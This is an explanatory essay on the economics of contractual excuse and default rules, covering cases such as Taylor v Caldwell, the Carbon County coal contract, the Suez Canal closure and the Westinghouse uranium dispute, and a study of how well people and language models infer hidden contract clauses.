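# Who should bear an unforeseen change: the economics of contractual excuse and default rules, and their use for AI agents

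## Contracts that do not say what happens when circumstances change

Contractual excuse releases a party from a promise, without any duty to pay damages, because circumstances changed after the parties made their contract. Courts grant it only in exceptional cases, and lawyers and economists still disagree about which cases those should be. Excuse is one of the rules that courts supply when a contract leaves a matter open.

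The classic English case is Taylor v Caldwell, which the Court of Queen's Bench decided in 1863. On 27 May 1861 the owners of the Surrey Gardens and Music Hall agreed to let two promoters use them for four concerts that summer, at £100 a day, starting on 17 June. On 11 June an accidental fire destroyed the hall. The agreement, which appears in full in Trans-Lex's *Taylor v. Caldwell*, had terms on how late the fireworks must start and where the public could dance, but none on fire. The promoters had already spent money on printing and advertising, and they sued the owners to get it back.

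Their lawyer relied on Paradine v Jane, a case of 1647 in which a tenant had to pay his rent although an enemy army had kept him off the land. A person who takes on a duty by contract must make it good despite any accident, the argument ran, "because he might have provided against it by his contract." On this view silence is already an answer, since a promise without exceptions covers every event. (The law may never have been quite that strict, as Prance (1986), in *Commercial Impracticability*, points out.)

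Mr Justice Blackburn, giving the court's judgment, kept the general rule but made an exception. Where both parties must have known from the start that performance depended on a particular thing continuing to exist, he implied a condition that the duty ends if the thing is destroyed without the promisor's fault. He drew on Roman rules about promises to hand over a slave who then dies, and on an English case about a horse that died before its keeper could return it. He reasoned that people making such contracts would generally agree to the condition "if it were brought to their minds", but he offered no evidence for this. The owners had pleaded a trade custom that fire ended such agreements, which would have been some evidence, but Blackburn did not base the decision on it.

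The court excused both sides. The promoters owed no rent and the owners owed nothing for the wasted advertising, so each side bore the loss the fire had caused it. The court said little in its judgment about whether this was the right way to divide the losses.

### What excuse takes away

The promisor owes a performance, and the promisee is entitled to receive it. In most contracts each side is both. The owners, for example, were promisors of the hall and promisees of the rent. A promisor who fails to perform and has no excuse is in breach. The usual remedy in common-law countries is expectation damages, meaning enough money to leave the promisee as well off as if the promisor had performed.

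Some invented figures for the concerts illustrate this. Suppose the promoters expected to take £1,000 at the doors, had spent £150 on advertising, and still had to pay £400 in rent and £250 to the singers. Performance would have left them with a profit of £200. After a breach they save the rent and the singers' fees, so they need £350 to be as well off, which covers the £200 profit and the £150 spent on advertising. *Contracts between Legal Persons* (Kornhauser and MacLeod 2010) notes that in the United States each side pays its own legal costs, so even a promisee who wins usually ends up somewhat worse off than if the contract had been performed.

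An excused promisor pays none of this. Givati, Kaplan and Listokin (2024), in *Excuse 2.0*, divide the American law of excuse into three doctrines:

- Impossibility applies when the promisor has no way to perform, as when a house burns down before the seller can hand it over.
- Impracticability applies when performance is possible but extremely difficult or costly. In a California case of 1916 the court excused a contractor who could have extracted the promised gravel only at ten or twelve times the usual cost.
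- Frustration of purpose applies when performance is still possible but has lost its point for the party paying for it.

The standard example of frustration is Krell v Henry. Henry hired rooms on Pall Mall for two days in June 1902 to watch the coronation processions of Edward VII. The processions did not take place on those days, and he refused to pay the £50 still due. Krell could still provide the rooms and was willing to, but the trial judge found an implied condition that the processions would take place. The report on Trans-Lex records that he relied on Taylor v Caldwell. Henry also won on appeal.

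For sales of goods, most American lawyers start from section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model commercial statute that the states enact as their own law. New York's version, published in the State Senate's *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions* (2014), frees a seller from liability for late delivery or non-delivery if performance has become impracticable through "a contingency the non-occurrence of which was a basic assumption" of the contract. Good-faith compliance with a government order can also excuse the seller. To be excused, the seller must not have "assumed a greater obligation", must notify the buyer, and, if some goods remain, must share them fairly among customers. Courts often ask whether the event was unforeseen or unforeseeable, but Prance observes that neither word is in the statute. The official comments contain "unforeseen" but not "unforeseeable".

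None of the doctrines excuses a party merely because the deal has turned out badly, but it is hard to tell which changes in circumstances they do excuse. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a New York court released a daycare centre from its lease because the state had ordered it to close. Another New York court held the clothing retailer Hugo Boss to its rent, reasoning that the state's ban was only temporary. Givati and colleagues find the two decisions hard to reconcile, since every pandemic closure was temporary.

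### Default rules and the hypothetical bargain

Excuse is a default rule, which means it applies unless the parties agree otherwise. Under the exception for a "greater obligation", a seller can promise to deliver whatever happens. A mandatory rule binds the parties whatever they write. American employment law has both kinds. In most states, either side may end a job at any time unless the contract provides otherwise, which is a default rule. The laws against discrimination are mandatory, so no contract can authorise an employer to break them.

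A court cannot avoid having some default. Even refusing to enforce any contract that leaves something out would be a default rule, and a drastic one, as Craswell (1998) argues in *Contract Law*. The principle that people should keep their promises doesn't help much in choosing a default. Stone (2026), in *Democratic Defaults*, cites an earlier argument by Craswell that theories based on the morality of promising don't explain how courts should fill gaps. In Taylor v Caldwell, for example, both sides could agree that promises bind and still disagree about whether the owners had promised a hall or had promised it only if it was still standing.

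The most common view in the economic literature is that a court should choose the term the parties would have agreed on if bargaining had cost them nothing. This is called the hypothetical bargain. To apply it, the court has to consider the risk as it stood before the event (ex ante), not after its effects are known (ex post). Before the fire, one side could have paid the other to take on the risk, leaving both better off, whereas afterwards any money one side recovered was the other's loss.

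The gain comes partly from differences in attitude to risk. A risk-averse person would rather pay a fixed sum than face a gamble with the same average loss. A 1 in 50 chance of losing £150 is an average loss of £3, but a risk-averse promoter might pay £5 to be rid of the risk. People buy insurance for the same reason, and an insurer with many such risks can treat each one as a cost close to its average loss.

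Suppose, again with invented figures, that the hall's owners would take on the promoters' risk for £4, perhaps because they could cheaply widen a fire policy they already held. A rent increase of £4.50 would then leave both sides better off, so the hypothetical bargain puts the loss on the owners. If the owners wanted £6 instead, no price would suit both sides, and the promoters would keep the risk. The same reasoning supports the proposal that the loss should fall on the superior risk bearer, the party who can prevent it or insure against it at lower cost. Blackburn's remark about what people would say if someone raised the matter is an early version of the hypothetical bargain, without the prices.

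The idea has limits. Kornhauser and MacLeod distinguish three things a court might look for: what these two parties would have agreed, what normal parties to such a deal would have agreed, and what would be efficient. The first calls for a default tailored to the pair, so the court has to work out their preferences and relative bargaining power. The second gives a majoritarian default, set at what most parties in that position would choose, which is easier for the court to work out but will be wrong for unusual parties. Craswell adds that if people misjudge a risk, the term they would have chosen may not be the one that serves them best. Some terms, such as price, have no best version, because a higher price moves money from one party to the other without enlarging the total. *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules* (Ben-Shahar, 2009) therefore argues that a court can fill in a missing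 price only by asking which party was the stronger bargainer.

Some default rules require a court to know very little about the deal. To award a disappointed buyer the difference between the market price and the contract price, a court needs only those two prices. In *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, Schwartz and Scott argue that the defaults commercial parties accept are rules of this kind, which work in almost any trade. Excuse seems to fit this model poorly, because a court must learn a lot about the deal to tell what the parties' basic assumptions were.

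### Why contracts have gaps

Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Contract Law*, calls a contract complete if it explicitly covers every relevant condition, which almost no real contract does. He uses "gap" more narrowly, for a case in which a contract gives no instruction even by implication. A contract that requires a wedding photographer to use a video camera if it is sunny, and to take only still pictures if it rains, has a gap because it gives no instruction for a cloudy day. A contract that reads "Photographer shall take wedding pictures on March 14" has no gap, because it implies that the photographer must turn up whatever happens.

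That definition is too narrow for questions of excuse. The owners' promise in Taylor v Caldwell also implied an answer for every event, and the dispute was about whether that answer should bind them. The definition of a gap must therefore include cases where the contract gives an answer that takes no account of what happened.

Contracts have gaps for several reasons, and Katz (2005), in *Contractual Incompleteness*, argues that the right response to a gap depends on its cause. Three causes matter most for excuse.

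One reason to leave a clause out is the cost of writing it. Katz imagines a clause about a cyberattack that shuts down electronic payments. Lawyers would charge $500 to write it, and a lawsuit over the missing clause would cost $500,000. Leaving it out is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of such an attack is below 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 2,000, the expected cost of a lawsuit is $250, so sensible parties save the fee. (This calculation ignores any harm from a court choosing a bad term, which would make the clause somewhat more worth having.) Parties who leave a clause out for this reason don't object to a court filling the gap. The court helps them most by supplying the term that most of them would have wanted, so that they can keep leaving it out.

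Parties may leave out a term for an event they know is possible because of the cost of writing it. Kornhauser and MacLeod describe a caterer who orders fresh fish for three o'clock and stresses that the event is important. The supplier's van has an accident, the fish does not arrive, and the caterer's reputation suffers. Both parties knew that vans have accidents, so the lack of a term covering one is weak evidence that the accident surprised them.

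A second cause of silence is that one party knows something and gains by not raising it. Katz illustrates this with Sherwood v Walker, an American case of 1887 about a cow that the parties took to be barren and that turned out to be fertile. The mistake concerned an existing fact, not a later change, but the reasons for silence are much the same. Katz suggests that the buyer may have inspected the cow more recently than the seller and guessed the truth. If so, a court that enforces the sale rewards him for keeping quiet. A rule that cancels the sale if the cow proves fertile, unless the contract provides otherwise, would give him a reason to raise the subject. Economists call this type of rule a penalty default, because at least one party dislikes it and must speak to escape it. If the secret is valuable enough, however, the informed party will accept the unfavourable rule and stay silent.

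The third cause is that nobody thought of the event. Blackburn said that the parties to the music hall contract "had not present to their minds the possibility of such a disaster". A rule that pushes people to disclose what they know achieves little here, since neither side was withholding anything. The parties also had no actual intention about the event, so the court has to assign the loss on other grounds, such as which party could more cheaply have prevented the fire or insured against it.

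All three causes leave the contract silent, so its text does not show which one is responsible. In Sherwood v Walker, the majority thought neither party had considered that the cow might be fertile. The dissenting judge thought the buyer had known he was taking a gamble, in which case the contract had no gap to fill. Katz lists further causes. Parties sometimes leave a term open on purpose so that they can bargain over it later, and a court that fills it in does not help them. Or an employee may have negotiated the contract carelessly, in which case the employer may welcome a court's help.

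### The order of the questions

According to Kornhauser and MacLeod, a court deciding a contract case must find the facts, work out what the parties owed each other given those facts, and impose a remedy. When a party asks to be excused, the second task has two steps. The court first asks whether the promise, read in context, already assigns the loss to one party. If it does not, the court must choose a default rule, considering the likely reason for the contract's silence, the parties' ability to bear the risk, and the rule's effect on people who make similar contracts later. The remedy may then be full damages, release with the return of money already paid, or possibly some division of the loss.

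An agent, meaning anyone who acts on the instructions of another person (the principal), faces similar questions when those instructions do not say what to do if circumstances change. Suppose the promoters had told a clerk to put up posters for the concerts on 12 June, the day after the fire. The instruction has no exception for a burned hall, so read literally it still applies. The clerk has to establish what has changed, ask whether the instruction was meant to cover it, and, if not, decide what the promoters would want done. An AI system acting for a user is in the same position. Unlike a court, the clerk and the AI system can often ask the principal before acting.

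## Decide whether the promise already allocates the risk

Suppose a farmer promises 100 pounds of peas for $25, and an earthquake then ruins the crop. On the strict view that the promoters' lawyer took in Taylor v Caldwell, the promise already covers earthquakes and pea shortages, so a court has no gap to fill. If courts always read promises this way, even a one-line contract is complete. O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* quotes the example from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield.

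Whether a contract has a gap depends partly on how courts read it. Parties who expect a strict reading can write in the exceptions they want, and if they write none, they have accepted the risk. But courts do not always read promises strictly, as Taylor v Caldwell showed, so a judge has to decide which losses the parties meant the promise to cover. This is hardest when neither party imagined the event.

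### Unknown events and known risks

George Triantis argued in *Contractual Allocations of Unknown Risks* (1992) that people can allocate a risk they never thought of by allocating a broader risk that they do know about. For example, a contract that puts the risk of price rises on the seller also covers a price rise from a cause that neither party imagined.

Suppose a shipowner charges a flat rate for each voyage. Her records show that one voyage in ten costs about $50,000 more than she planned, because of problems such as storms, strikes and breakdowns. She can add $5,000 to every rate and accept the risk of overruns without listing their causes. Even if an overrun comes from something that has never happened before, the extra $5,000 per voyage still covers overruns on average, provided that new causes don't make them much more frequent or much larger than her records suggest.

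That proviso matters a lot, because an event with no precedent may also be far more expensive than anything in the records. In that case the shipowner has taken on the risk, in Triantis's sense, but at a price that does not reflect its true size.

### Kull's windfall principle

When the parties have not allocated a risk even in broad terms, many economic writers would have the court look for the superior risk bearer. Kull (1991), in *Mistake, Frustration, and the Windfall Principle of Contract Remedies*, thought that courts in fact leave the loss, or the windfall, where it has fallen. He found support for this rule in English and American cases, though judges had never acknowledged it. Under the rule, courts do not make the parties go ahead with an exchange that is still to come or reverse one that has already taken place. If the contract fails halfway through, both sides may walk away, but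 neither can recover its wasted spending or the value of what it has already given the other.

With the invented figures for the concerts in Taylor v Caldwell, strict enforcement would have cost the owners of the burned hall £350 in damages. Under Kull's rule they owe nothing, and the promoters lose their £150 of advertising and the £200 profit they expected. Krell v Henry ended in much the same way. Henry did not have to pay the £50 still due for the rooms, and Krell kept the £25 Henry had already paid, but only because Henry dropped his claim to it on appeal.

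Results under the windfall rule depend heavily on when payment is made. If the promoters had paid all £400 of the rent before the fire, they would have lost that as well. Parties who know the rule can choose when to pay, so the payment schedule is another way to divide the risk.

Kull used the rule to attack the idea of gap-filling. He argued that if the law forbade judges to fill gaps of this kind, the gaps would not exist. The parties would know in advance who would bear a loss if they wrote nothing, so their silence would allocate the risk. He also argued that excuse cannot spread risk efficiently, as economists want it to, which leaves fairness as the main reason for a court to step in. A legal system then has to choose between the benefits of freedom of contract and those of letting judges improve on private bargains. Yet O'Keefe also quotes Kull as writing, "Common sense sets limits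 to a promise, even where contractual language does not."

### The Carbon County coal contract

Posner (1986), in *Northern Indiana Public Service Co. v. Carbon County Coal Co.*, gives the best-known judicial statement that a price term can settle who bears the risk. In 1978 NIPSCO, an Indiana electric utility, agreed to buy about 1.5 million tons of coal a year for 20 years from a mine in Wyoming. The starting price was $24 a ton, and escalation clauses had raised it to $44 by 1985. The parties fixed the quantity and made the adjusted contract price a floor, so renegotiation could only raise it. NIPSCO accepted these terms because it wanted an assured supply of low-sulphur coal.

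Then electricity from neighbouring utilities became cheaper than electricity generated from Carbon County's coal. The state regulator allowed NIPSCO a rate increase but ordered it to buy the cheaper power wherever it could. NIPSCO could no longer expect its customers to pay for the coal. It decided to stop taking deliveries, and in April 1985 it asked a federal court to excuse it from the contract. After a six-week trial, the jury awarded the mine's owners $181 million. The mine, which had no other customer, shut down soon afterwards.

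NIPSCO first argued that the mine's link to a railroad made the contract illegal, but the appeals court rejected this. NIPSCO also relied on a force majeure clause, which excuses performance when listed events occur. The clause let it stop taking coal if government orders "wholly or partly" prevented it from using the coal. Posner, writing for the appeals court, held that the regulator had only stopped NIPSCO from passing the cost on to its customers, not from using the coal. He wrote that the clause would have applied if the regulator had closed a plant because of pollution.

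On the question of excuse, Posner held that the "whole purpose" of a fixed-price contract is to divide risk so that the buyer gains if the market price rises and the seller gains if it falls. He thought the doctrines of excuse exist to carry out what the parties presumably intended, so they do not apply where the contract explicitly assigns the risk. A government order had led to the loss, but he thought this made no difference because governments affect prices all the time and a fixed price covers those changes too. Triantis made a very similar argument six years later.

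A promise can assign a loss without requiring anyone to go on performing. The mine's owners had also asked for an order making NIPSCO take the coal, and Posner refused it. He gave the example of coal that costs $20 a ton to mine and sells for $40 under the contract, when the buyer can get coal elsewhere for $10. Forcing the sale would mean spending $20 a ton to mine coal that is available for $10. If the court awards damages instead, the mine can close and the buyer still pays for having guessed wrong.

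The opinion is less convincing when it describes the contract as a gamble on rising fuel costs. Posner conceded that the regulator would probably have made NIPSCO pass any gains on to its customers, so the utility had little to win from such a bet, and it seems to have wanted secure supplies more than a chance of profit. The price floor is better evidence of how the parties allocated the risk, because it shows that they had considered a fall in the price of coal and agreed a term that favoured the seller. A single fixed price with no floor would be much weaker evidence of what they had in mind.

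### What both parties took for granted

Melvin Eisenberg's *Impossibility, Impracticability, and Frustration* (2009) gives the main argument on the other side. People rely on many assumptions so basic that they never think to state them. The promoters in Taylor v Caldwell did not specify that the hall must still be standing in June, because neither side would have seen any point in writing that down. Eisenberg argued that courts should give effect to such a shared assumption just as they would to an express condition. On his view, the lack of an exception may show only that the parties thought it too obvious to mention. He also favoured relief for some promisors whose costs rise so steeply that their loss far exceeds what the parties could reasonably have expected them to risk.

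Alan Sykes, who has analysed excuse as an economist, raised a different doubt. The parties may have chosen a fixed price only because it was the cheapest contract to write. In Craswell's example in O'Keefe, it would suit both parties to release the seller if her costs rise by more than 127 percent, but a court may have no reliable way to measure those costs, some of which may be lost opportunities elsewhere. The parties may then settle for a fixed price without that exception, although neither wanted the seller to bear an unlimited loss. Triantis's argument shows that a fixed price can cover extreme events, but we need further evidence to show that particular parties wanted it to.

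O'Keefe shows how much depends on the way an event is described, using an example from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law. During the crisis that followed Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal, a shipowner agrees to carry wheat from Texas to Iran at a flat rate. A few days after the ship sails, fighting closes the canal. The usual route through the canal is 10,000 miles, and the route round Africa is 13,000. The shipowner refuses to finish the voyage without more money.

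Described broadly, the event is a voyage that cost more than the shipowner planned. A flat rate puts that risk on her, so on Triantis's approach the contract has no gap. Described narrowly, the event is a war that closed the canal while the ship was at sea. The contract has no term about that, and if both parties took an open canal for granted, the shipowner could at least ask for relief on Eisenberg's approach. She would probably still fail, because the crisis had been going on for months when she signed and she can hardly say she never considered that the canal might close. She is also bound under the *Restatement*.

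If the canal had closed without warning, the two approaches could lead to different results, and the size of the loss would start to matter. A route that is 30 percent longer looks like the ordinary risk of a flat rate. But American courts have sometimes excused promisors whose costs rose about tenfold, as in the California gravel case of 1916, so they do not treat every increase, however large, as part of a broad risk that performance will cost more than planned.

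The narrow description has the opposite defect of making every event count as unforeseen, because nobody foresees an event in all its detail. NIPSCO could point to a regulator's orders of December 1983 and February 1984, which no one had predicted in 1978. In *Northern Ind. Public Serv. v. Colo. Westmoreland, Inc* (1987), a judge in the Northern District of Indiana described the same breach more simply, saying that NIPSCO had concluded it did not need so much low-sulphur coal, at least at Carbon County's price.

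A court should not choose a description because it gives the result the court prefers. The contract's other terms can help it choose. NIPSCO and the mine had one clause for events that prevented the use of coal and another that set a minimum price, so they had already separated the risk of being unable to use coal from the risk of a change in its price. The regulator's orders fell into the second category. The shipowner's flat rate is weaker evidence because it does not show whether the parties had considered extreme costs.

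### An experiment with hidden clauses

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested how much the rest of a contract reveals about a missing term. They took real contracts, hid a clause the parties had negotiated, described a dispute the clause would have settled, and asked readers to choose the right outcome from four options. Because they knew the hidden clause, they could mark the answers right or wrong, which researchers cannot do when a contract has a real gap.

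They began with three contracts from American court files, which the AI models were unlikely to have seen in training:

- A talent agency had booked a rapper for a concert at a fee of $40,000, and an injury forced him to cancel. The hidden clause gave the agency its commission anyway, unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation.
- An injured worker hired a law firm for a share of whatever he recovered. A day later he accepted $60,000 from his employer without consulting the firm. Under the hidden clause he owed the full fee.
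- A drinks company told its bottle supplier that it expected to need 110,000 extra bottles, and later refused to take them. The hidden clause let the supplier charge for stock that it held because of an order or a forecast.

The readers included 465 members of the public, 77 law students, and 48 lawyers and judges. Six large language models also answered. The law students did only slightly better than the public. Guessing would score 25%.

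| Who answered, and what they saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| Members of the public, three contracts | 55% |
| Lawyers and judges, three contracts | 59% |
| Language models, three contracts | 88% |
| Language models, contracts rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |
| Language models, only the contract's title and the dispute | 68% |
| Language models, 119 recent contracts | 87% |
| Of those, clauses that matched the usual market or legal default | 94% |
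| Of those, clauses that reversed it | 60% |

The difference between the lawyers and the public was not statistically significant, and on the bottle contract the lawyers did worse. Most of those who got it wrong assumed that the buyer owed money only for signed purchase orders, which is a sensible guess about supply contracts in general.

A follow-up question tested whether readers understood the clause's details, such as what would make the agency lose its commission. About 26% of the human readers answered both questions correctly, compared with 54% of the models' attempts and 6% expected from guessing. The models answered the first question about the bottle contract correctly in 84 runs, but they didn't pick the right price for the bottles in any of them. In nearly all of those runs, they chose the contract price that appeared elsewhere in the document.

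Most important for interpretation, models that saw only the title beat guessing by 43 points, compared with 63 points when they read the contract. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the particular text. Taking the contract away did not lower the models' scores for the law firm or the bottles, but it brought them down almost to the level of guessing for the concert.

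To check that the three contracts were not unusually easy, Arbel and Hoffman ran the models on 119 contracts from recent filings with the American securities regulator. An AI model wrote the questions, and a separate check, also assisted by a model, sorted the hidden clauses into usual and unusual ones. The overall score stayed about as high. The models did best on standard documents such as promissory notes (98%) and worst on indemnification provisions (61%), which the parties tend to negotiate individually. All six models missed the same five clauses, each of which reversed a usual default. One of these clauses let a licence holder transfer its rights to anyone without the owner's consent. Agreement among several models is therefore poor protection against error when a deal is unusual.

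Arbel and Hoffman note that a score of 60% on unusual terms still beats every group of people they tested. That comparison is weak, because those people never saw the 119 contracts, and the lawyers scored 59% on the three earlier ones, which is practically the same.

In another test, they used a new set of contracts and asked the models only which side should win. On disputes that the models usually got wrong from the description alone, reading the contract raised their score from 26% to 49%, about what random guessing would achieve.

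### Hidden terms and events that nobody considered

The experiment is good evidence that readers can often infer from the written parts of a contract how the parties dealt with a risk they had discussed. It is much weaker evidence about an event that neither party considered, and Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that the gaps they studied were artificial. Parties who negotiate a clause tend to adjust the price and the neighbouring clauses to fit it. The concert contract had a separate sentence preserving the agency's commission after a cancellation, so readers could infer the hidden clause from it. In Taylor v Caldwell, by contrast, nobody had adjusted the rent or any other term to allow for a fire.

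Arbel and Hoffman are not sure whether unwritten terms are easier or harder to predict than written ones. They might be easier, because people tend to write down what is not obvious. But the gaps that reach court may be harder, because they may involve surprises or disagreements that the parties chose not to settle.

A prediction of a hidden clause can be checked against what the parties agreed, but for an event that nobody considered, a court can only ask what they would have agreed, and no record can confirm the answer. The models' success without the contract suggests that they have learned a lot about what parties usually agree. Their predictions could therefore help a court identify a majoritarian default, but the court should not treat them as evidence that these particular parties had already allocated the risk.

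A closer test would use contracts signed shortly before a surprise such as the pandemic, and new contracts the same parties signed afterwards. Researchers could give a model the earlier contract and ask it to predict the new clause. This test would still be imperfect, because the parties would know about the risk by then and might price it differently.

Arbel and Hoffman would leave the decision to judges but let each side offer a model's prediction as evidence, disclosing the model and the prompt so that the other side can challenge it. They also suggest that parties could name a model in the contract and consult it before signing. If both sides had seen how the model would fill a gap and still left it open, their silence would look more like agreement with the prediction. But one of them might have disliked the prediction and not wanted to reopen the negotiation, so a court would still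 have to find out why they wrote nothing.

### Leaving the decision for later

Triantis's approach works only if the parties can recognise a category of risk in advance. O'Keefe considers agreements that people make now and want to last after advanced AI has radically changed the economy or the distribution of political power. For these agreements, even the categories of risk may be unclear. He recommends that the parties agree in advance to accept certain later decisions, made with better information and under standards the parties have set. The legal tools for this include options, the doctrines of excuse, flexible standards such as "best efforts", duties to renegotiate, and arbitration or other decisions by a third party.

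These tools can fail too. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a vague standard, and a duty to negotiate doesn't oblige the parties to agree. One side may have become much stronger by the time they negotiate. O'Keefe suggests settling in advance what happens if the talks fail, for example by requiring the stronger side to pay heavily.

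## Identify the party better able to bear the risk

Sometimes neither the wording of a promise nor its context shows who should carry a loss. Posner and Rosenfield (1977), in *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law*, proposed that a court should then find out which party could have dealt with the risk at lower cost, and leave the loss there. (This is Richard Posner, then a law professor, who wrote the Carbon County opinion nine years later.)

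Their argument applies the hypothetical bargain, since a party who can deal with a risk cheaply will accept it for a small change in the price. The same reasoning applies whether performance has become impossible or only very expensive. *In Defense of the Impossibility Defense* cites their article for the view that both cases fall under one general doctrine.

### Prevention, estimation and pooling

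A court applying the test considers three matters in order:

1. Prevention. If the promisor could have prevented the event at reasonable cost, the promise stands.
2. Estimation. If neither side could have prevented it, the court asks who could better judge how likely the event was and how large the loss would be.
3. Pooling and insurance. The court also asks who could more cheaply have spread the risk over many contracts or bought cover against it.

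How well a party can estimate a loss affects the cost of insuring against it. Lando explains in *When should contract obligations be relieved under changed circumstances?* that a party who knows the probability and likely size of a loss can arrange more efficient insurance.

A firm with many contracts can insure itself by pooling the risk. A shipowner, for example, can add $5,000 to every rate to pay for the occasional costly voyage. A firm with only one contract can charge the same extra amount, but that will not cover the loss if it happens. The large firm's advantage depends on the losses being independent. If one event can cause all of them at once, more contracts only make the possible loss bigger.

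The court excuses the promisor only if the promisee is the superior risk bearer. This is not the usual result, because promisors generally understand the risks of their own performance better than their customers do (Camero 2015, *Mission Impracticable*).

*Economic Analysis of Contract Law After Three Decades* (Eric Posner, 2003), a critical survey, describes an exception in which a seller cannot insure against a strike by its own workforce, but the buyer can easily arrange to get the goods from someone else. If a strike stops delivery, the test favours excusing the seller. This assumes that the seller could not have prevented the strike at reasonable cost. Employers can often avoid a strike by offering better terms, and if the seller could reasonably have done so, the court would not need to compare the parties' ability to insure.

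According to Camero, the economist Christopher Bruce accepted the test but suggested two changes. He wanted courts to consider what each side did to limit the loss after the event. He also wanted them to give less weight to the better-informed party's access to cheap insurance, because that party often has the stronger bargaining position and can shift the risk to the other side anyway.

Camero takes Bruce's second point as evidence against the whole approach, since it suggests that real parties don't give risks to the side that knows most about them. But an informed party who shifts a risk to the other side has to accept a worse price, provided the other side understands the risk. If the other side doesn't understand it, the bargain reflects that ignorance, and a court has little reason to copy that bargain.

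### A worked example

Suppose a seller agrees to build a pump for a buyer's factory. There is a 1 percent chance that a flood at the seller's plant will destroy the pump before delivery, and the buyer would then lose $200,000 in production. The buyer's expected loss is therefore $2,000.

The buyer already has insurance against stoppages and can extend it to cover this one for $2,400. The seller knows little about the factory, so he would have to spend $1,500 on an appraisal of what a stoppage would cost the buyer and $3,000 on insurance, for a total of $4,500.

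The buyer should bear this risk. The seller would cut his price by up to $4,500 to be rid of it, and the buyer would accept it for any cut above $2,400. A cut of $3,000 leaves the seller $1,500 better off and the buyer $600 better off. If the contract does not mention floods, the court should excuse the seller.

Now suppose the seller could spend $100 to keep the finished pump on a raised platform, which would reduce the chance of losing it to 0.2 percent. If his insurance premium falls in proportion, it drops from $3,000 to $600.

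| Cost | Buyer bears the risk | Seller bears it, no platform | Seller bears it, with platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal | $0 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Platform | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Insurance | $2,400 | $3,000 | $600 |
| Total | $2,400 | $4,500 | $2,200 |

The seller's total is now $200 below the buyer's, so the answer flips and the court should hold him to the promise.

This result assumes that the seller will build the platform only if he carries the risk. If the buyer could require a platform in the contract and check that it was there, her premium would fall to $480. Adding $100 for the platform brings the total to $580, far less than any of the three totals in the table. A cheap precaution is therefore a reason to put the risk on the promisor mainly when the promisee can't arrange for it, for instance because she doesn't know that the works can flood.

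### The Suez Canal closure

The *Restatement*'s example of a shipowner carrying wheat from Texas to Iran closely resembles a real dispute, which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided in *Transatlantic Financing Corporation v. United States of America* (1966). Watson (2026), in *Contracts, Cold War, and Foreign Policy*, found 2,031 later references to the case in a legal database.

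Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company in July 1956. On 2 October, during the resulting crisis, the operator of the SS Christos agreed to carry a cargo of wheat to Iran for the United States government. The contract named the ports but not the route. The ship left Galveston on 27 October, and six days later Egypt blocked the canal with sunken vessels. The Christos went round the Cape of Good Hope, which Watson says added 18 days to the voyage, and arrived on 30 December. The operator sued for the extra cost of the detour, $43,972, which was about 14 percent of the contract price of $305,842.92.

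Judge Skelly Wright required the operator to show that something unexpected had happened, that neither agreement nor custom had allocated the risk, and that performance had become commercially impracticable. He accepted that the closure was unexpected. Both sides must have known that the canal might become dangerous, but he did not treat the risk as already allocated, since people are often too busy to provide for every danger they know about. The claim failed on the third requirement because the wheat could survive the longer route, the ship was fit to sail it, and the extra cost was too small to make performance impracticable.

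In reaching this result, Wright compared the parties much as Posner and Rosenfield would eleven years later. He thought the operator was at least as able as the government to buy insurance. Shipowners could best calculate what other routes would cost, and therefore how much insurance they needed. They also followed international troubles closely because these affected their trade.

The comparison is less one-sided than he made it sound. Neither party could have kept the canal open, though the operator could limit the cost by changing course early. The operator also knew more about the cost of a detour, but it is much less clear that it knew more about the probability of one. The customer was the United States government, which had its own diplomats dealing with the crisis and, according to Watson, was probably sending the wheat as part of a foreign aid programme. The government could also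 absorb a loss of $44,000 far more easily than most shipping companies.

Watson notes that the crisis raised freight rates, which also supports the court's answer. An operator with other ships free for hire would have earned more on them, and this would have offset part of its loss on the Christos. The government had no such gain to offset a higher price for carrying its wheat. But an operator with only one ship would have gained nothing until that ship had finished its longer voyage, so the strength of this argument depends on the size of the fleet.

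Excuse would not have given the operator what it wanted anyway. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that if the contract had really become impossible to perform, its price would no longer apply, and the operator should have claimed a reasonable payment for the whole voyage. Instead, the operator wanted to keep the contract price and have the government pay for the detour as well, and Judge Wright suspected this was because the price was good for the operator.

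### The Westinghouse uranium contracts

The sums were far larger in the Westinghouse dispute. Westinghouse built nuclear power plants and had also promised to supply electric utilities with uranium. Its contract with Florida Power & Light, which the appeals court describes in *Florida Power Light Company v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation*, fixed the price of all the uranium the plant would need in its first ten years.

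Westinghouse had contracts to sell uranium at an average of $9.50 a pound, but by 1976 the market price was $40. *Uranium Industry 1976 and Its Problems* reports an estimate that fulfilling the contracts would cost the company $2 billion over two decades. At a loss of $30.50 a pound, that implies about 66 million pounds of uranium. Westinghouse told the utilities that section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code excused it from delivering, and they sued.

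Westinghouse could not control the price of uranium, but it could have protected itself against a rise. Each time it promised uranium to a utility, it could have bought the same amount or contracted with a producer for later delivery. It reportedly had only enough uranium for 19 percent of its commitments. If producers had asked for much more than $9.50, Westinghouse would at least have learned in time that it was charging too little.

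The economist Paul Joskow examined the dispute in *Commercial impossibility, the uranium market, and the Westinghouse case* (1976), published as a journal article in 1977. Binger (1979), a Caltech thesis that cites Joskow, considered the argument that uranium producers had invested too little because they could not get contracts for their future output. Binger's models described firms in general, but their conclusions broadly supported the argument. If the argument is right, Westinghouse may have contributed to the shortage by not buying ahead, since a large early order would have given producers a reason to open mines. The price rise would then not have been entirely an outside event.

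Westinghouse probably also knew more about the market. The trial court in the Florida case found that Westinghouse was supposedly more expert in nuclear energy, although the utility was better at drafting contracts.

Pooling, however, suggests that the utilities were better able to bear the risk. Westinghouse had many uranium contracts, but this gave it no protection because they all lost money at the same time for the same reason. Each utility had only a fraction of the total exposure and might have spread the cost over many electricity bills, though the Carbon County case shows that a regulator may not allow this.

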